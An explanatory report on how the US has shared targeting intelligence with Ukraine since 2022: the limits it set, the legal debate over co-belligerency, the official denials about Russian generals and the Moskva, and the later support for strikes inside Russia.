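# The US government's position on sharing targeting intelligence with Ukraine

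## What targeting intelligence is and how the US first limited it

Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has supplied Ukraine with weapons, money and intelligence while maintaining that it is not at war with Russia. Some of the intelligence helps Ukrainian forces find and hit Russian forces. *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph (Jones, 2026), reports that US officials have described the sharing as unprecedented in breadth and speed. Under President Joe Biden, officials set limits on it. Ukraine alone decided what to strike, and the US would not help it kill Russia's top leaders or hit targets on Russian soil. The US loosened the limit on strikes in Russia in later years, and in March 2025 President Donald Trump's administration suspended the sharing for several days.

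The limits stem from the question of how far a state can help another find targets and still say that it is not fighting. The answer depends largely on which part of the targeting work it does.

### From detection to strike

Armies divide up the work of targeting in different ways, but it can be described in seven steps. Suppose the target is a Russian command post in a village behind the front.

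1. Detect: a satellite, aircraft or listening post picks up unusual activity, such as heavy radio traffic from one spot.
2. Identify: analysts work out that the building holds a headquarters and not, say, a repair shop.
3. Locate: they fix its position precisely enough for a weapon, and soon enough that the staff have not moved on.
4. Choose: planners pick this post over other possible targets and match it to a weapon.
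5. Decide: a commander confirms that the target is lawful and orders the strike.
6. Attack: a crew fires the shell, rocket or missile.
7. Assess damage: analysts check fresh images or radio traffic to see whether the post still works.

US officials acknowledged helping with the early steps of targeting but denied any part in the decision. John Kirby, then the Pentagon press secretary, said in May 2022 that Ukraine combined its own intelligence with what the US and others supplied, and that the Ukrainians then "make their own decisions". Officials told CNN (2022) that US intelligence on Russian troops in Ukraine could include the vehicles and types of personnel at a particular location. That covers detecting and identifying targets, and at least some of the work of locating them. Kirby would not give examples of what the US shared, so it was unclear whether the US also helped assess damage.

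Intelligence about command posts is hard to classify as targeting or non-targeting. Michael Schmitt's *Are We at War?* (Articles of War, 2022) quotes a New York Times report that the US had concentrated on giving Ukraine the location of Russia's mobile headquarters, which move often, and that Ukraine added its own intercepts before firing. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How US military aids Ukraine with information, not just weaponry* (2022), Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University, described a vaguer sort of tip. The Americans might mention a lot of radio traffic just west of a certain town, and Ukraine might send an electronic warfare unit to listen, which could find a headquarters with generals in it. Gustafson does not count the American tip as targeting information.

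That seems fair for a tip at the first step, but much less so for coordinates of a headquarters, which leave Ukraine little to do except choose, decide and fire. Kirby's statement that Ukraine makes the decision is true in both cases, so it reveals little about how much the US contributes. The US also has some influence over the choice of targets. The Pentagon acknowledged "an element of curation" to protect its sources, and what the US holds back may never reach Ukraine's list of possible targets.

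Targeting intelligence is information precise and recent enough to help choose, locate or strike a particular target. Age matters as much as precision. Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, complained on 1 March 2022 that knowing where a Russian tank had been 12 hours earlier did nothing to prevent bloodshed, the Associated Press reported. General battlefield intelligence is broader and stays useful for longer. It covers the size and layout of Russian forces, their supply and their likely line of advance, which helps a general staff to plan but can't be used to aim a weapon.

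Missile warning is notice that Russia has launched a missile or is about to, which lets Ukraine send alerts to phones so that people can shelter, and switch on air defences to intercept the missile. Just Security's *What Just Happened*, an analysis of the March 2025 suspension, distinguishes these warnings from data on the location of Russian forces and weapons stores, which Ukraine can use to attack. The two differ more in how Ukraine uses them than in the information itself. For example, Ukraine can use the position of a Russian launcher that is about to fire to warn the city under threat, and to strike the launcher if a Ukrainian battery is within range. Calder Walton, an intelligence historian interviewed in the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing* (2025), said that Ukraine relies heavily on US intelligence both to stop incoming missiles and to attack Russian targets.

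### The first limits, March to May 2022

The first public statement of a limit came a week into the war, on 3 March 2022, when Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told MSNBC that intelligence sharing and targeting was "a fine line". Smith said the US was giving Ukraine some intelligence, but not the real-time targeting that American troops had received in conflicts such as Iraq, which he said "steps over the line" into taking part in the war (Washington Examiner, *US withholding intelligence from Ukraine for fear of perceived involvement*).

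Hours later, a reporter asked White House press secretary Jen Psaki whether there was any discussion of sharing intelligence in real time. "We have been sharing it real time," Psaki replied, adding that Ukraine could use the information to "inform and develop their military response" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2022).

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, saw an apparent contradiction between Smith and Psaki. They did contradict each other on speed, but they may not have on targeting, because Psaki did not use the word. Smith seems to have meant the kind of feed that guides a weapon to its target, and Psaki quick information about Russian movements that Ukraine could use as it saw fit. Still, a "military response" includes attacks, so the White House was already describing more than help with taking cover.

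Members of Congress wanted the US to share more intelligence with Ukraine, and to share it faster. The Wall Street Journal reported on 8 March that the White House had changed its guidance to the Pentagon and the spy agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles. The change followed congressional concern that Ukraine was not getting real-time targeting data, according to *The United States and Allies Provide Military and Intelligence Support to Ukraine* (2022), a survey published for the American Society of International Law. On 17 March General Paul Nakasone, the director of the National Security Agency, told a House hearing that he had not seen better sharing of actionable intelligence in his career.

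A geographic limit remained. The Associated Press reported that US personnel at times withheld intelligence they believed Ukraine could use to retake land it had lost before 2022. That land was Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and the parts of the eastern Donbas region held by Russian proxies. The limit became a problem on 26 March, when Russian commanders announced that they were shifting their effort to the Donbas. On 1 April, Mike Turner, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, initiated a bipartisan classified letter of protest. The following week, Senator Tom Cotton asked Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin whether Ukraine was getting intelligence for operations in Crimea and the proxy-held Donbas. Austin conceded that the guidance "was not clear in that regard" and promised a new version the same day.

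On 8 April, the office of Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, removed the restrictions on intelligence for operations to retake Donbas and Crimea, and on 14 April Haines informed Congress. The dates come from the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner leads charge on intel sharing in Donbas region and Crimea* (2022), a release that praises Turner and criticizes the administration. People familiar with the directive also told the Associated Press of a change in the same week, and Stars and Stripes (2022) carried a similar account from another unnamed source.

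The US changed the kind of intelligence it shared as well as the area it covered. It had previously described Russian capabilities in the Donbas and Crimea, but it now reportedly gave Ukraine targeting data for offensives to recapture those regions.

US officials treated Crimea as part of Ukraine when sharing intelligence. One intelligence official said that the sharing covered the whole country, "including in areas held by Russia before the 2022 invasion". The US could therefore share intelligence on a command post in Sevastopol, in Crimea, but not on one in Belgorod, just across the Russian border, or on Russian forces in Belarus. Some people familiar with the directive still found it ambiguous, and wondered whether officers might delay or trim information about targets in Crimea. Eight Republican senators were still concerned after the change, and wrote to Haines on 11 April asking for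 intelligence to help Ukraine retake "every inch" of its territory, naming Crimea and the Donbas (Rubio, Burr and colleagues, 2022).

A month later The Washington Post, citing unnamed US and Ukrainian officials, described two prohibitions, which The Moscow Times' *U.S. Curbs Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine* (2022) summarised on 12 May. The US would not share information that would help Ukraine kill the most senior Russian leaders or attack Russian targets outside Ukraine's borders. These leaders included Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, according to The National Interest's *A Fine Line*. Lower-ranking generals formally fell outside the ban, but a defence official told the Post that the US was not "actively helping them kill generals of any kind". Press reports about dead generals had called this looser practice into question the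 week before.

At least the border rule predated the Moscow Times report, which called both prohibitions new. The Associated Press had described limits on information about forces in Russia and Belarus in April, and CNN had reported on 5 May that the US was declining to share potential targets inside Russia. The rule apparently did not last, since The Nightly's *United States to provide Ukraine with intelligence for long-range missile strikes* relays a later Wall Street Journal report about strikes on Russian energy sites.

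Officials said such limits were meant to protect the sources of the intelligence and to avoid escalation with a nuclear-armed Russia. Scott Anderson, a former State Department official, gave the Post a legal reason for them. He argued that if the US supplied targeting information, it would be directing Ukrainian forces as its proxy, and Russia could arguably respond in kind.

### When intelligence makes a state a party to the conflict

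Anderson's worry is about the US becoming a party to the conflict, meaning a state legally at war, whose forces the enemy may lawfully attack. Denying this status would not settle whether the US had it, because under the Geneva Conventions of 1949 an armed conflict between states exists as a matter of fact, even if one of them refuses to recognise it. But the status would not make US help unlawful, since the US may assist Ukraine in collective self-defence. *At war?* (Wentker, 2023) adds that Russia would gain no right to use force against a Western state merely because that state had become a party. The law on when states may fight would still forbid Russia to attack the state's soldiers, even though the law on how to fight would treat them as targets.

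Lawyers disagree about when sharing intelligence makes a state a party to the conflict. Schmitt, in Articles of War, sets aside Anderson's idea of direction because the US plainly does not control Ukrainian forces. He instead judges the support itself by whether the supporting state intends to contribute to specific operations, how far the support benefits them, how integral it is to them, and how soon the recipient uses it. By this test, general information about Russian intentions or the layout of Russian forces would not make the supplier a party, but passing on the exact position of a command post so that Ukraine can shell it would.

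This test is hard to reconcile with the US position, because who makes the targeting decision is not one of its four factors. The test covers defence as well as attack, so intelligence that lets Ukrainian forces quickly avoid a specific Russian strike also meets it, and some missile warnings might too. Schmitt concluded in May 2022 that, if the press reports were accurate, the supporting states "arguably have become parties to the conflict". He called this conclusion tentative because few facts were public and states had not agreed on a test.

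Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, had taken a narrower view in a 2008 handbook. He wrote that support closely tied in space and time to harm against the enemy could be an act of war, but that intelligence support could not. Wentker takes a position between the two. For a state to become a party, its contribution must connect directly to harm, and the states must coordinate closely enough that each has a role in deciding how they conduct their joint operations. The state must know what it is doing, but it need not intend to become a party.

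Kirby's formula helps the US legally, since a US that truly stays out of the decisions would not meet the second condition. It may not be a complete defence, because Wentker would also find enough coordination where partners' decisions are so aligned that their contributions build on one another. A routine in which Ukraine asks about a target and the US confirms the target's position begins to look like that. Gabutti (2022) drew on Wentker's earlier work in *Intelligence sharing* and judged that giving Ukraine the positions of Russian headquarters did not make the US a party to the conflict. Under Schmitt's test, the same act probably would if the US meant it to enable a strike.

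Marko Milanovic, the other lawyer commentators cite most on this subject, differs from Schmitt mainly by focusing on complicity. His four posts on intelligence sharing, which begin with Milanovic (2021), *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, deal largely with when the supplier shares responsibility for an unlawful act by the recipient. In Gabutti's summary, the supplier does so if it means to facilitate the act, is almost certain that the recipient will misuse the intelligence, or deliberately avoids finding out. Marchant (2022), in *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, reads both lawyers as accepting that shared intelligence could at some point make a state a party to the conflict. A Russian command post is a lawful target, so helping to hit one could make the US a party on Schmitt's test without making it complicit in an unlawful act.

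A German case lends some support to the idea that supplying a target differs from deciding to attack it. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia and killed ten civilians. The German air force had put the bridge on a list of possible targets, and the victims' families sued Germany. Marchant explains that the Federal Constitutional Court found no breach because the listing was only a "temporary and abstract assessment" and not a final decision to attack. But the case was about compensation, and Germany belonged to the alliance that did the bombing, so the ruling does not help settle whether supplying targets makes a state a party to a conflict. Marchant also doubts that all the blame belongs to whoever fires. In 2016 a US-led coalition mistakenly struck forces aligned with the Syrian government near Deir ez-Zor, after an early misidentification had influenced the decisions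 of everyone later in the process.

The US government seems to have published no legal opinion on whether sharing intelligence with Ukraine makes it a party to the war. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual accepts "qualified neutrality", the idea that a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression, but that idea concerns the duties of neutral states, not what makes a state a party. Beyond the manual, *The United States and Allies Provide Military and Intelligence Support to Ukraine* relies on press accounts of an internal debate, including one official's warning that American legal definitions of entering the war "are not Mr. Putin's definitions".

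The US has been more definite about when its own partners are co-belligerents. Wentker notes that in the 2003 Iraq war it held that a state was not its co-belligerent if the state's contribution had "no direct nexus with belligerent or hostile activities". It later counted those "directly supporting hostilities against a common enemy" as co-belligerents. Under the later wording, the US itself could well be a co-belligerent if it passed on the coordinates of a command post, because the wording does not depend on who decides to fire.

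## The 2022 denials about Russian generals and the cruiser Moskva

On 4 and 5 May 2022, American news organisations reported that US intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals and sink the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. US officials were the sources for both stories, so the administration could hardly deny them outright and instead denied particular parts of them.

### The report on the generals

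Unnamed "senior American officials" told The New York Times that US intelligence had helped Ukraine target and kill many of the Russian generals who had died in the war (Barnes, Cooper and Schmitt, *U.S. Intelligence Is Helping Ukraine Kill Russian Generals, Officials Say*, 2022). Ukraine said about 12 generals had died, a figure US officials would not confirm. RFE/RL's *U.S. Reportedly Provided Intelligence That Helped Sink Russian Flagship* (2022) reported at least eight confirmed deaths.

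The US mainly gave Ukraine the locations of Russia's mobile headquarters and predictions of Russian troop movements, which it based partly on Moscow's secret battle plan for the Donbas. It also confirmed targets that Ukraine had found and pointed out new ones, according to the Times report quoted in Axios' *Pentagon denies U.S. is providing Ukraine intel to kill Russian generals*.

The officials did not claim that the US had picked out generals for Ukraine to kill. They also declined to say how many had died because of American help, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Intelligence Is Helping Ukraine Kill Russian Generals* (2022). Task & Purpose cited a Times report that the US had not provided intelligence on Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, who had just visited the Donbas.

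The size of the American contribution is therefore unknown, and Russian habits of command probably also played a part in the generals' deaths. Mick Mulroy, a former Pentagon official, told ABC News that Russian officers do not delegate authority, so generals go forward to give orders in person. *Officials push back on report US intel helping Ukraine target Russian generals* (Seyler, 2022) includes his comments and the official responses.

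The Times originally wrote in its opening sentence that the US was providing "intelligence that has helped Ukrainians target and kill" many of the generals. In another version, it changed this to "intelligence about Russian units", which is closer to how officials described the sharing. The headline still said the US was helping to kill generals.

### Intent, persons and decisions

Adrienne Watson, a National Security Council spokesperson, called the headline "misleading" and the framing "irresponsible". "We do not provide intelligence with the intent to kill Russian generals," she said.

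Kirby also said at a Pentagon briefing on 5 May that the US did not tell Ukraine where senior Russian commanders were on the battlefield, and that it did not "participate in the targeting decisions" of Ukraine's forces. The National Interest's *Pentagon Denies Helping Ukraine ‘Target’ Russian Generals* quotes nearly identical words from the published transcript. Kirby added that the Ukrainians had "a lot more information than we do".

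Watson's denial was about intent, and Kirby's were about people and decisions. Neither spokesperson denied that US intelligence had helped Ukraine kill generals. The Washington Examiner's *Actionable US intelligence proving to be the 'difference maker'* called Kirby's answer "a non-denial denial of sorts". Other officials conceded to Seyler that Ukraine could combine US intelligence with its own to target Russian leaders.

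To see how much the denials rule out, suppose US analysts find the headquarters of a Russian army in a village and send Ukraine the coordinates. Ukrainian operators listen to radio traffic from the village and conclude that senior officers are there. A Ukrainian commander orders a rocket strike, which kills a general.

Watson's denial could still be true if the US passed on the coordinates to help Ukraine disrupt Russian command, rather than to kill the general. But generals work in army headquarters, so the US could easily have foreseen the death. The denial depends on separating what the US wanted from what it knew was likely, which gets harder each time such a strike kills a general.

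Kirby's denial about decisions holds up well in this example. Ukraine checked the target, chose to attack it and fired.

The denial about the generals is strained. An official told Seyler that the US shared the movements of units and command posts, but not of individual leaders. Following a named general from place to place is different from finding a cluster of antennas and vehicles, but the location of a headquarters is also the location of whoever is commanding from it. Kirby's statement is accurate only if it refers to intelligence that identifies the leader.

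In mid-2022 Ukraine used American intelligence and targeting information to fire rockets at the headquarters of Russia's 58th Combined Arms Army in the Kherson region, killing generals and staff officers. The headquarters moved repeatedly, and each time the Americans found it and the Ukrainians destroyed it, according to Adam Entous's investigation in The New York Times (2025). After the first strike, the US knew who was likely to be inside. It may still have been aiming to weaken the 58th Army's ability to fight, but it could no longer treat the deaths of generals as an unexpected side effect.

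### The Moskva

The Moskva, a guided-missile cruiser with a crew of 510, sank on 14 April 2022. US officials said two Ukrainian Neptune anti-ship missiles had hit it, while Moscow blamed a fire. It was the largest Russian warship sunk in combat since the Second World War, according to NBC New York's *US Intel Helped Ukraine Sink Russian Flagship Moskva, Officials Say*.

NBC News reported the American role on 5 May. According to the summary in the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence guided Ukraine in missile attack that sank Russian flagship*, the Ukrainians had asked about a ship in the Black Sea, and the US had identified it as the Moskva and provided its location. *US provided intel that helped Ukraine target Russian warship, sources say* (Bertrand and Lillis, 2022) gave a similar account from CNN's own sources, in which Ukrainian forces had already spotted a warship and called their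 American contacts to identify it.

The Associated Press's *Official* (2022) also reports an unnamed American official as saying that the US had shared the Moskva's location with Ukraine before the strike. The official described this as part of wider intelligence sharing on Russian ships, which were attacking the Ukrainian coast. The official added that Ukraine alone had decided to sink the Moskva, and that the US had not known of the plan until afterwards.

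Kirby issued a statement the same day, reproduced in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2022), that began, "We did not provide Ukraine with specific targeting information for the Moskva." He also denied that the US had been involved in the decision or the operation, or had known beforehand that Ukraine intended to attack.

The US denied that it was involved in the decision to strike or knew of it beforehand. Both denials fit the press reports, although CNN's sources left it unclear whether the US knew that Ukraine would strike. The denial about "specific targeting information" is much harder to accept. If the location was up to date, telling Ukraine what the ship was and where to find it was sharing targeting intelligence in the ordinary sense. Kirby may have meant something narrower, such as a continuous track good enough to aim a missile, but he did not define the term in the statement.

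In Entous's later account, the Americans volunteered the Moskva's name, whereas in the 2022 reports the Ukrainians had asked for it. American and Ukrainian naval officers were on a routine intelligence-sharing call, Entous writes, when a ship appeared on their radar screens and the Americans exclaimed that it was the Moskva. The Ukrainians thanked them and hung up. The story comes from a former senior US officer quoted in the Times, and Ukrinform's *Anger, surprise, panic* repeats the quotation.

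The Ukrainian navy rejected the Times account. *The Navy responded to the NYT article* (Shostal, 2025) reports that the navy's spokesman, Dmytro Pletenchuk, said that "we did not receive any coordinates" for the cruiser and that the navy had planned and carried out the whole operation. If that is right, Kirby's denial is easier to defend. However, the navy had an obvious interest in claiming the success. The American official who acknowledged sharing the location was admitting something the administration would rather have kept quiet, which makes the official's account more credible, at least on the location.

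The American reaction supports the rest of Kirby's statement, since people who had taken part in the decision would not have been surprised by it. US officials were angry that Ukraine had given no warning and surprised that it had missiles able to reach the ship. They also panicked, because the administration had not meant to help Ukraine attack such a potent symbol of Russian power.

Yet Jones notes that the US kept sharing intelligence about Russian ships after the sinking. Later in 2022 the administration let the US Navy give Ukraine the positions of Russian warships just outside Crimea's territorial waters for use in drone strikes, although this kind of help had caused panic in April.

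### Rocket coordinates and "points of interest"

Two later reports are harder to reconcile with Kirby's claim that the US did not participate in targeting decisions. On 9 February 2023, *The Washington Post* described how Ukraine used HIMARS and the M270, American-designed launchers that fire satellite-guided rockets. Three senior Ukrainian officials and a senior US official said the US and its allies had provided or confirmed coordinates for "the vast majority of strikes", according to the *Kyiv Independent*'s account of the *Post* report.

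Ukrinform's *Before Ukraine fires HIMARS, Pentagon confirms targets* reports that Ukrainian troops chose a target and sent it to their senior commanders, who forwarded it to American personnel at a base elsewhere in Europe. The Americans then checked the coordinates. When Ukraine used weapons that were not American, it usually chose targets independently, the article adds. One Ukrainian official said Ukraine called off a rocket strike if Washington did not supply coordinates for it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *WP* (2023).

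According to The Atlas News, the US official said the arrangement was a way to improve accuracy and save scarce ammunition, and that Ukraine did not seek American approval. The Ukrainian official said the aim was to persuade Washington to keep supplying long-range weapons.

Even without a formal approval step, the US could prevent a strike by not replying to a Ukrainian request. How often it did so is unclear, and a refusal might have meant only that analysts could not find the target. Still, being able to stop a strike gave the US some part in the decision to launch it. This influence depended on the weapon. Ukraine sank the Moskva with its own missiles, and did not need American coordinates to be allowed to fire them.

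Entous's 2025 investigation described an operation called Task Force Dragon at the US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany. Each morning, American and Ukrainian officers together decided which Russian units, equipment and infrastructure to prioritize. US and allied intelligence officers then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages for Russian positions. The task force gave Ukraine the coordinates "so they could shoot at them", according to The New York Times' *Key takeaways from United States’ secret military partnership with Ukraine*.

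To protect their sources, the Americans showed Ukraine only coordinates, sorted by priority, on a secure system. Mykhailo Zabrodskyi, a Ukrainian general, recalled asking why Ukraine should trust the coordinates. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who led the American side, would reply, "Just trust that when you shoot, it will hit it."

In the war's first year, the task force vetted and oversaw virtually every HIMARS strike. Jones adds that it reviewed Ukrainian target lists, advised on where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. The US therefore helped choose targets, as well as detect, identify and locate them. In 2024, American and British officers went further in Crimea, where they were to "oversee virtually every aspect of each strike", including the missiles' flight paths.

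This evidence does not prove that Kirby was lying on 5 May 2022, and his words may have been accurate that day. The Wiesbaden process was only starting that month, with a single stationary target as a trial, and the rocket campaign came later. By the end of the summer, though, the US could no longer accurately say that it did not "participate". It could still have said that it did not make Ukraine's targeting decisions, but it was plainly taking part in the process that led to them.

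### Concealment or a real limit

Officers at US European Command had argued about what to call the Russian positions they passed on. Some were happy with "targets", but others preferred "intel tippers" because Russian forces often moved and someone would have to verify the information on the ground. Major General Timothy Brown, the command's intelligence chief, settled on "points of interest", and "tracks of interest" for threats in the air. One US official told Entous that, if asked, officers could then deny having passed a target to the Ukrainians and "legitimately not be lying".

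This is the best evidence that the wording was meant to hide participation. Jones concludes that such terms built plausible deniability into the system, and quotes a European intelligence chief who said of NATO officials working on Ukrainian operations, "They are part of the kill chain now." In May 2022, the Columbia Journalism Review had similarly judged the Times headline accurate and the official pushback an attempt to reassert deniability. President Biden reportedly phoned Austin, Haines and CIA director William Burns on 6 May to tell them the leaks should stop.

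But the wording can't have hidden much from Moscow. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on 5 May that Russian troops were "well aware" that the US, Britain and NATO were constantly giving Ukraine intelligence. The denials make more sense as a way to avoid embarrassing President Vladimir Putin in public, since boasting by US officials might have added to the pressure on Russia to retaliate.

The denials can also be read as describing a limit that US officials really observed. The Gerasimov case supports this reading. US intelligence learned that Gerasimov planned to visit the front, and Washington kept this from Ukraine for fear that a strike would lead to uncontrollable escalation. Ukraine found out anyway. American officials asked it not to attack but were told that the attack had already begun, according to Armed Forces Press' *U.S. Tried To Stop ‘Decapitation Strike’ Of Head Russian General*.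 The strike killed dozens of Russians but left Gerasimov unharmed.

Here the US withheld the location of a particular leader, as Kirby said it did, and Ukraine made its own decision against American wishes. The US seems to have applied this limit most firmly to the few leaders whose deaths it feared most, but the officials who spoke to Seyler in May 2022 could not say whether a hard rule barred sharing intelligence on them. For the generals at the 58th Army's headquarters, the US supplied the location and left the firing to Ukraine.

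## Intelligence for strikes inside Russia, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the US refused to help Ukraine attack targets on Russian soil. By August 2026, American and Ukrainian sources were telling The Atlantic that the US was supplying targeting data for strikes on Russian energy sites. Biden and Trump made a series of exceptions to the ban without announcing its end. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted American missiles while increasing its help with Ukrainian drone strikes.

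### Permission to fire and data to aim

The US can limit Ukrainian strikes on Russia by setting conditions on the weapons it supplies and by deciding what targeting intelligence to share. Control over intelligence reaches further because it affects any weapon that depends on American data, whoever made it.

Suppose Ukraine wants to hit an ammunition depot 100 miles inside Russia with a Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, and Britain agrees. Ukraine needs the exact positions of the storage buildings and of the Russian air defences, so that the missile can fly around them. If the US withholds this data, Ukraine can still fire, but it may waste a scarce missile on an empty building or lose it on the way. A sensible commander might well call off the strike, even with Britain's permission.

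Ukraine doesn't need American permission to launch its own drones, but American data can help them reach their targets. The US may therefore still be helping with strikes inside Russia even when it bans Ukraine from firing American missiles there.

### The first exceptions, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, the US banned sharing intelligence with Ukraine for attacks on Russian territory. Jones recounts that officials told The Wall Street Journal the ban was meant "to reduce the risk of broadening the conflict". The US also barred Ukraine from using American weapons for long-range strikes inside Russia.

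The Biden administration did not cut off intelligence when Ukraine attacked Russia with its own weapons. Ukraine hit oil refineries and, by May 2024, radar stations that warn Russia of incoming ballistic missiles. US officials worried more about the strikes on the radars, which are part of Russia's defence against a nuclear attack.

Biden made the first known exception in May 2024, when Russian forces were attacking across the border near Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. Politico reported on 30 May that Biden had secretly let Ukraine fire American weapons at Russian territory in that area to defend itself. The ban on long-range strikes remained. The permission mainly covered weapons, but Entous's investigation in The New York Times found that the Americans in Wiesbaden could also support strikes within the permitted zone.

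A second exception covered intelligence for strikes much deeper in Russia. The administration let the CIA request "variances", or exemptions from the ban, to support particular strikes. In September 2024 it approved one for a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles north of the Ukrainian border. The depot supplied Russian forces in Kharkiv and in Kursk, a Russian region that Ukrainian troops had entered the month before. CIA officers told Ukraine what the depot held, where it was vulnerable and which air defences lay on the way. They also calculated how many drones were needed and plotted roundabout routes for them. Ukraine then attacked the depot with its own long-range drones.

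The US planned much of the Toropets attack in addition to locating the target. Ukraine supplied and launched the drones, so the US could still say that the decision was Ukraine's. A variance also left the ban formally in place, so officials could keep citing it while approving exceptions.

In November 2024 the Biden administration allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS, American ballistic missiles with a range of nearly 190 miles, at targets inside Russia. The permission came after North Korean troops entered the war on Russia's side, according to *Pentagon has blocked Ukraine from striking deep inside Russia* (2025). Formally, it covered the use of a weapon, but Jones writes that the US used the variance process when it supplied long-range missiles for new types of targets in Russia, so the permission probably came with intelligence.

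### The Pentagon review of 2025

Trump told Time magazine before taking office that it had been a mistake to let Ukraine hit Russia with American weapons. His administration did not publicly withdraw the permission, but from late spring 2025 Ukraine needed case-by-case approval under a procedure devised by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy. Just Security reports that the procedure gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the final say over strikes inside Russia with American-made weapons, and with other weapons that relied on US intelligence.

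The Wall Street Journal revealed the review, which the Pentagon had not announced, on 23 August. The Journal found that the process had effectively blocked ATACMS strikes on Russia for months, according to Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*. Two US officials told the Journal that the Pentagon had refused at least one Ukrainian request.

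The review also covered Britain's Storm Shadow because the missile depends on US targeting data, as Firstpost notes. This gave Hegseth a veto over the use of a missile that another country had made and supplied. It is unclear from the reports whether he ever vetoed a Storm Shadow strike.

The review was secret, so the administration gave no public reason for it. Trump's worry about prolonging the war may have been one reason. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones to attack military airfields deep inside Russia. Officials told The Atlantic that Trump was privately frustrated and feared the attack would lengthen the war, according to a summary of the report in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025).

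While the Pentagon was blocking Ukraine's long-range missile strikes inside Russia, Trump publicly blamed Biden for holding Ukraine back. In a post days before the Journal's story, he wrote that it was "very hard, if not impossible, to win a war" without attacking the invader's country. Crooks and Liars' *Hegseth Blocked Long-Range Missile Strikes Inside Russia By Ukraine* (2025) quotes the post.

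### Data for strikes on Russian energy

While the review held back American missiles, the US was helping Ukraine attack Russian oil refineries with drones. The Financial Times reported on 12 October 2025 that this help had been going on since the summer. Ukraine used US intelligence to choose the drones' routes, altitude and timing to evade air defences. Three of the newspaper's sources said Washington was closely involved in every stage of planning, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Intelligence Helps Ukraine Strike Russian Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The US had not publicly acknowledged any of this.

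Espreso's *U.S. has helped Ukraine strike Russian oil refineries for months* (2025) adds that the change followed a phone call between Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky in July. The Financial Times' sources said the aim was to weaken Russia's economy and push Putin into peace talks. If they were right, Trump saw attacks on Russia as a way to shorten the war only weeks after fearing that they would prolong it.

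The Wall Street Journal had reported on 1 October that the US would provide intelligence for long-range missile strikes on refineries, pipelines, power stations and other energy sites. Trump had recently authorised the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to help, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US to provide Ukraine with intelligence for missile strikes* (2025). Reuters reported that the US was also asking its NATO allies for similar support. The White House did not immediately comment. TWZ's *U.S. To Give Ukraine Intel For Attacks On Critical Energy Targets* describes the policy as preparation for a possible transfer of longer-range weapons.

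The two newspapers seem to disagree about when the help began, since officials told the Journal that it was a first for the Trump administration. The Journal was writing about missiles and the Financial Times about drones, so the US may have started with Ukrainian drones in the summer and extended its help to missiles in the autumn. The Journal's sources may also not have known about the earlier help, or may have chosen not to mention it.

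In December 2025 Entous published a second investigation, *The Separation* (title and date from CSIS's *Adam Entous on U.S.-Ukraine Relations in 2025*, 2026). He found that, beyond energy targets, CIA and US military officers had permission to share targeting intelligence for drone attacks on key parts of Russia's defence industry, including factories that make chemicals for explosives. Harici's *NYT report reveals increased CIA intelligence support for Ukraine strikes* also relays his account that the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, kept the agency's staff in Ukraine at full strength and increased funding for its programmes there.

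Ukraine still had the final say on targets, according to *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (Kasapoglu, 2025), which matches the US position since 2022. But if the US helped at every other stage, as the Financial Times' sources said, the final say was about the only part of the process that Ukraine handled alone.

### The recovery in 2026

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence may have helped Ukraine strike near Moscow. According to a summary by the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026), senior Ukrainian officials saw signs that Trump was leaning towards more support, but remained sceptical because he had changed his mind before.

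Politico reported in early August that intelligence sharing had returned to its earlier high level after the breakdown of 2025. It quoted Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying, "I don't want to get into any specifics, but it has improved." John Cornyn, a Texas Republican on the committee, agreed that Ukraine's success on the battlefield seemed to have improved its access to intelligence. "Everybody loves a winner," he said. Military Times quotes both senators and describes the sharing as back at "full strength".

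The Atlantic, in a more specific report published by 10 August, said the intelligence included "targeting packages" for strikes on Russian troops in Ukraine and on energy infrastructure inside Russia. Its sources said intelligence was the only thing the US still gave Ukraine free of charge, and credited Ratcliffe with keeping it free.

According to a summary by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026), Ratcliffe also told Trump about heavy Russian losses, which some estimates put at more than 40,000 troops a month. A Western intelligence official thought such evidence helped keep Trump on Ukraine's side. The Atlantic suggested a further motive: strikes that cut Russian oil exports would also affect China and India, major buyers that Trump was already pressing through trade policy.

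The senators publicly confirmed that sharing had improved, and Warner said it had helped Ukraine gain an edge, but neither confirmed that the US was supplying targets inside Russia. That claim comes from unnamed officials, as do the accounts of Toropets, the Pentagon review and the refinery campaign. Several newsrooms published similar accounts over nearly two years, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about the main point, although details such as start dates are less certain.

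Moscow's response to the reports was fairly mild. Kremlin spokesman Peskov said that one could only guess what intelligence the US was passing to Ukraine, and that it was obvious that NATO and the US were using their whole infrastructure to collect and share it. Koshelenko (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, quotes these remarks without a date. The remarks resemble what Peskov said in May 2022, when the US was still refusing to share targets in Russia.

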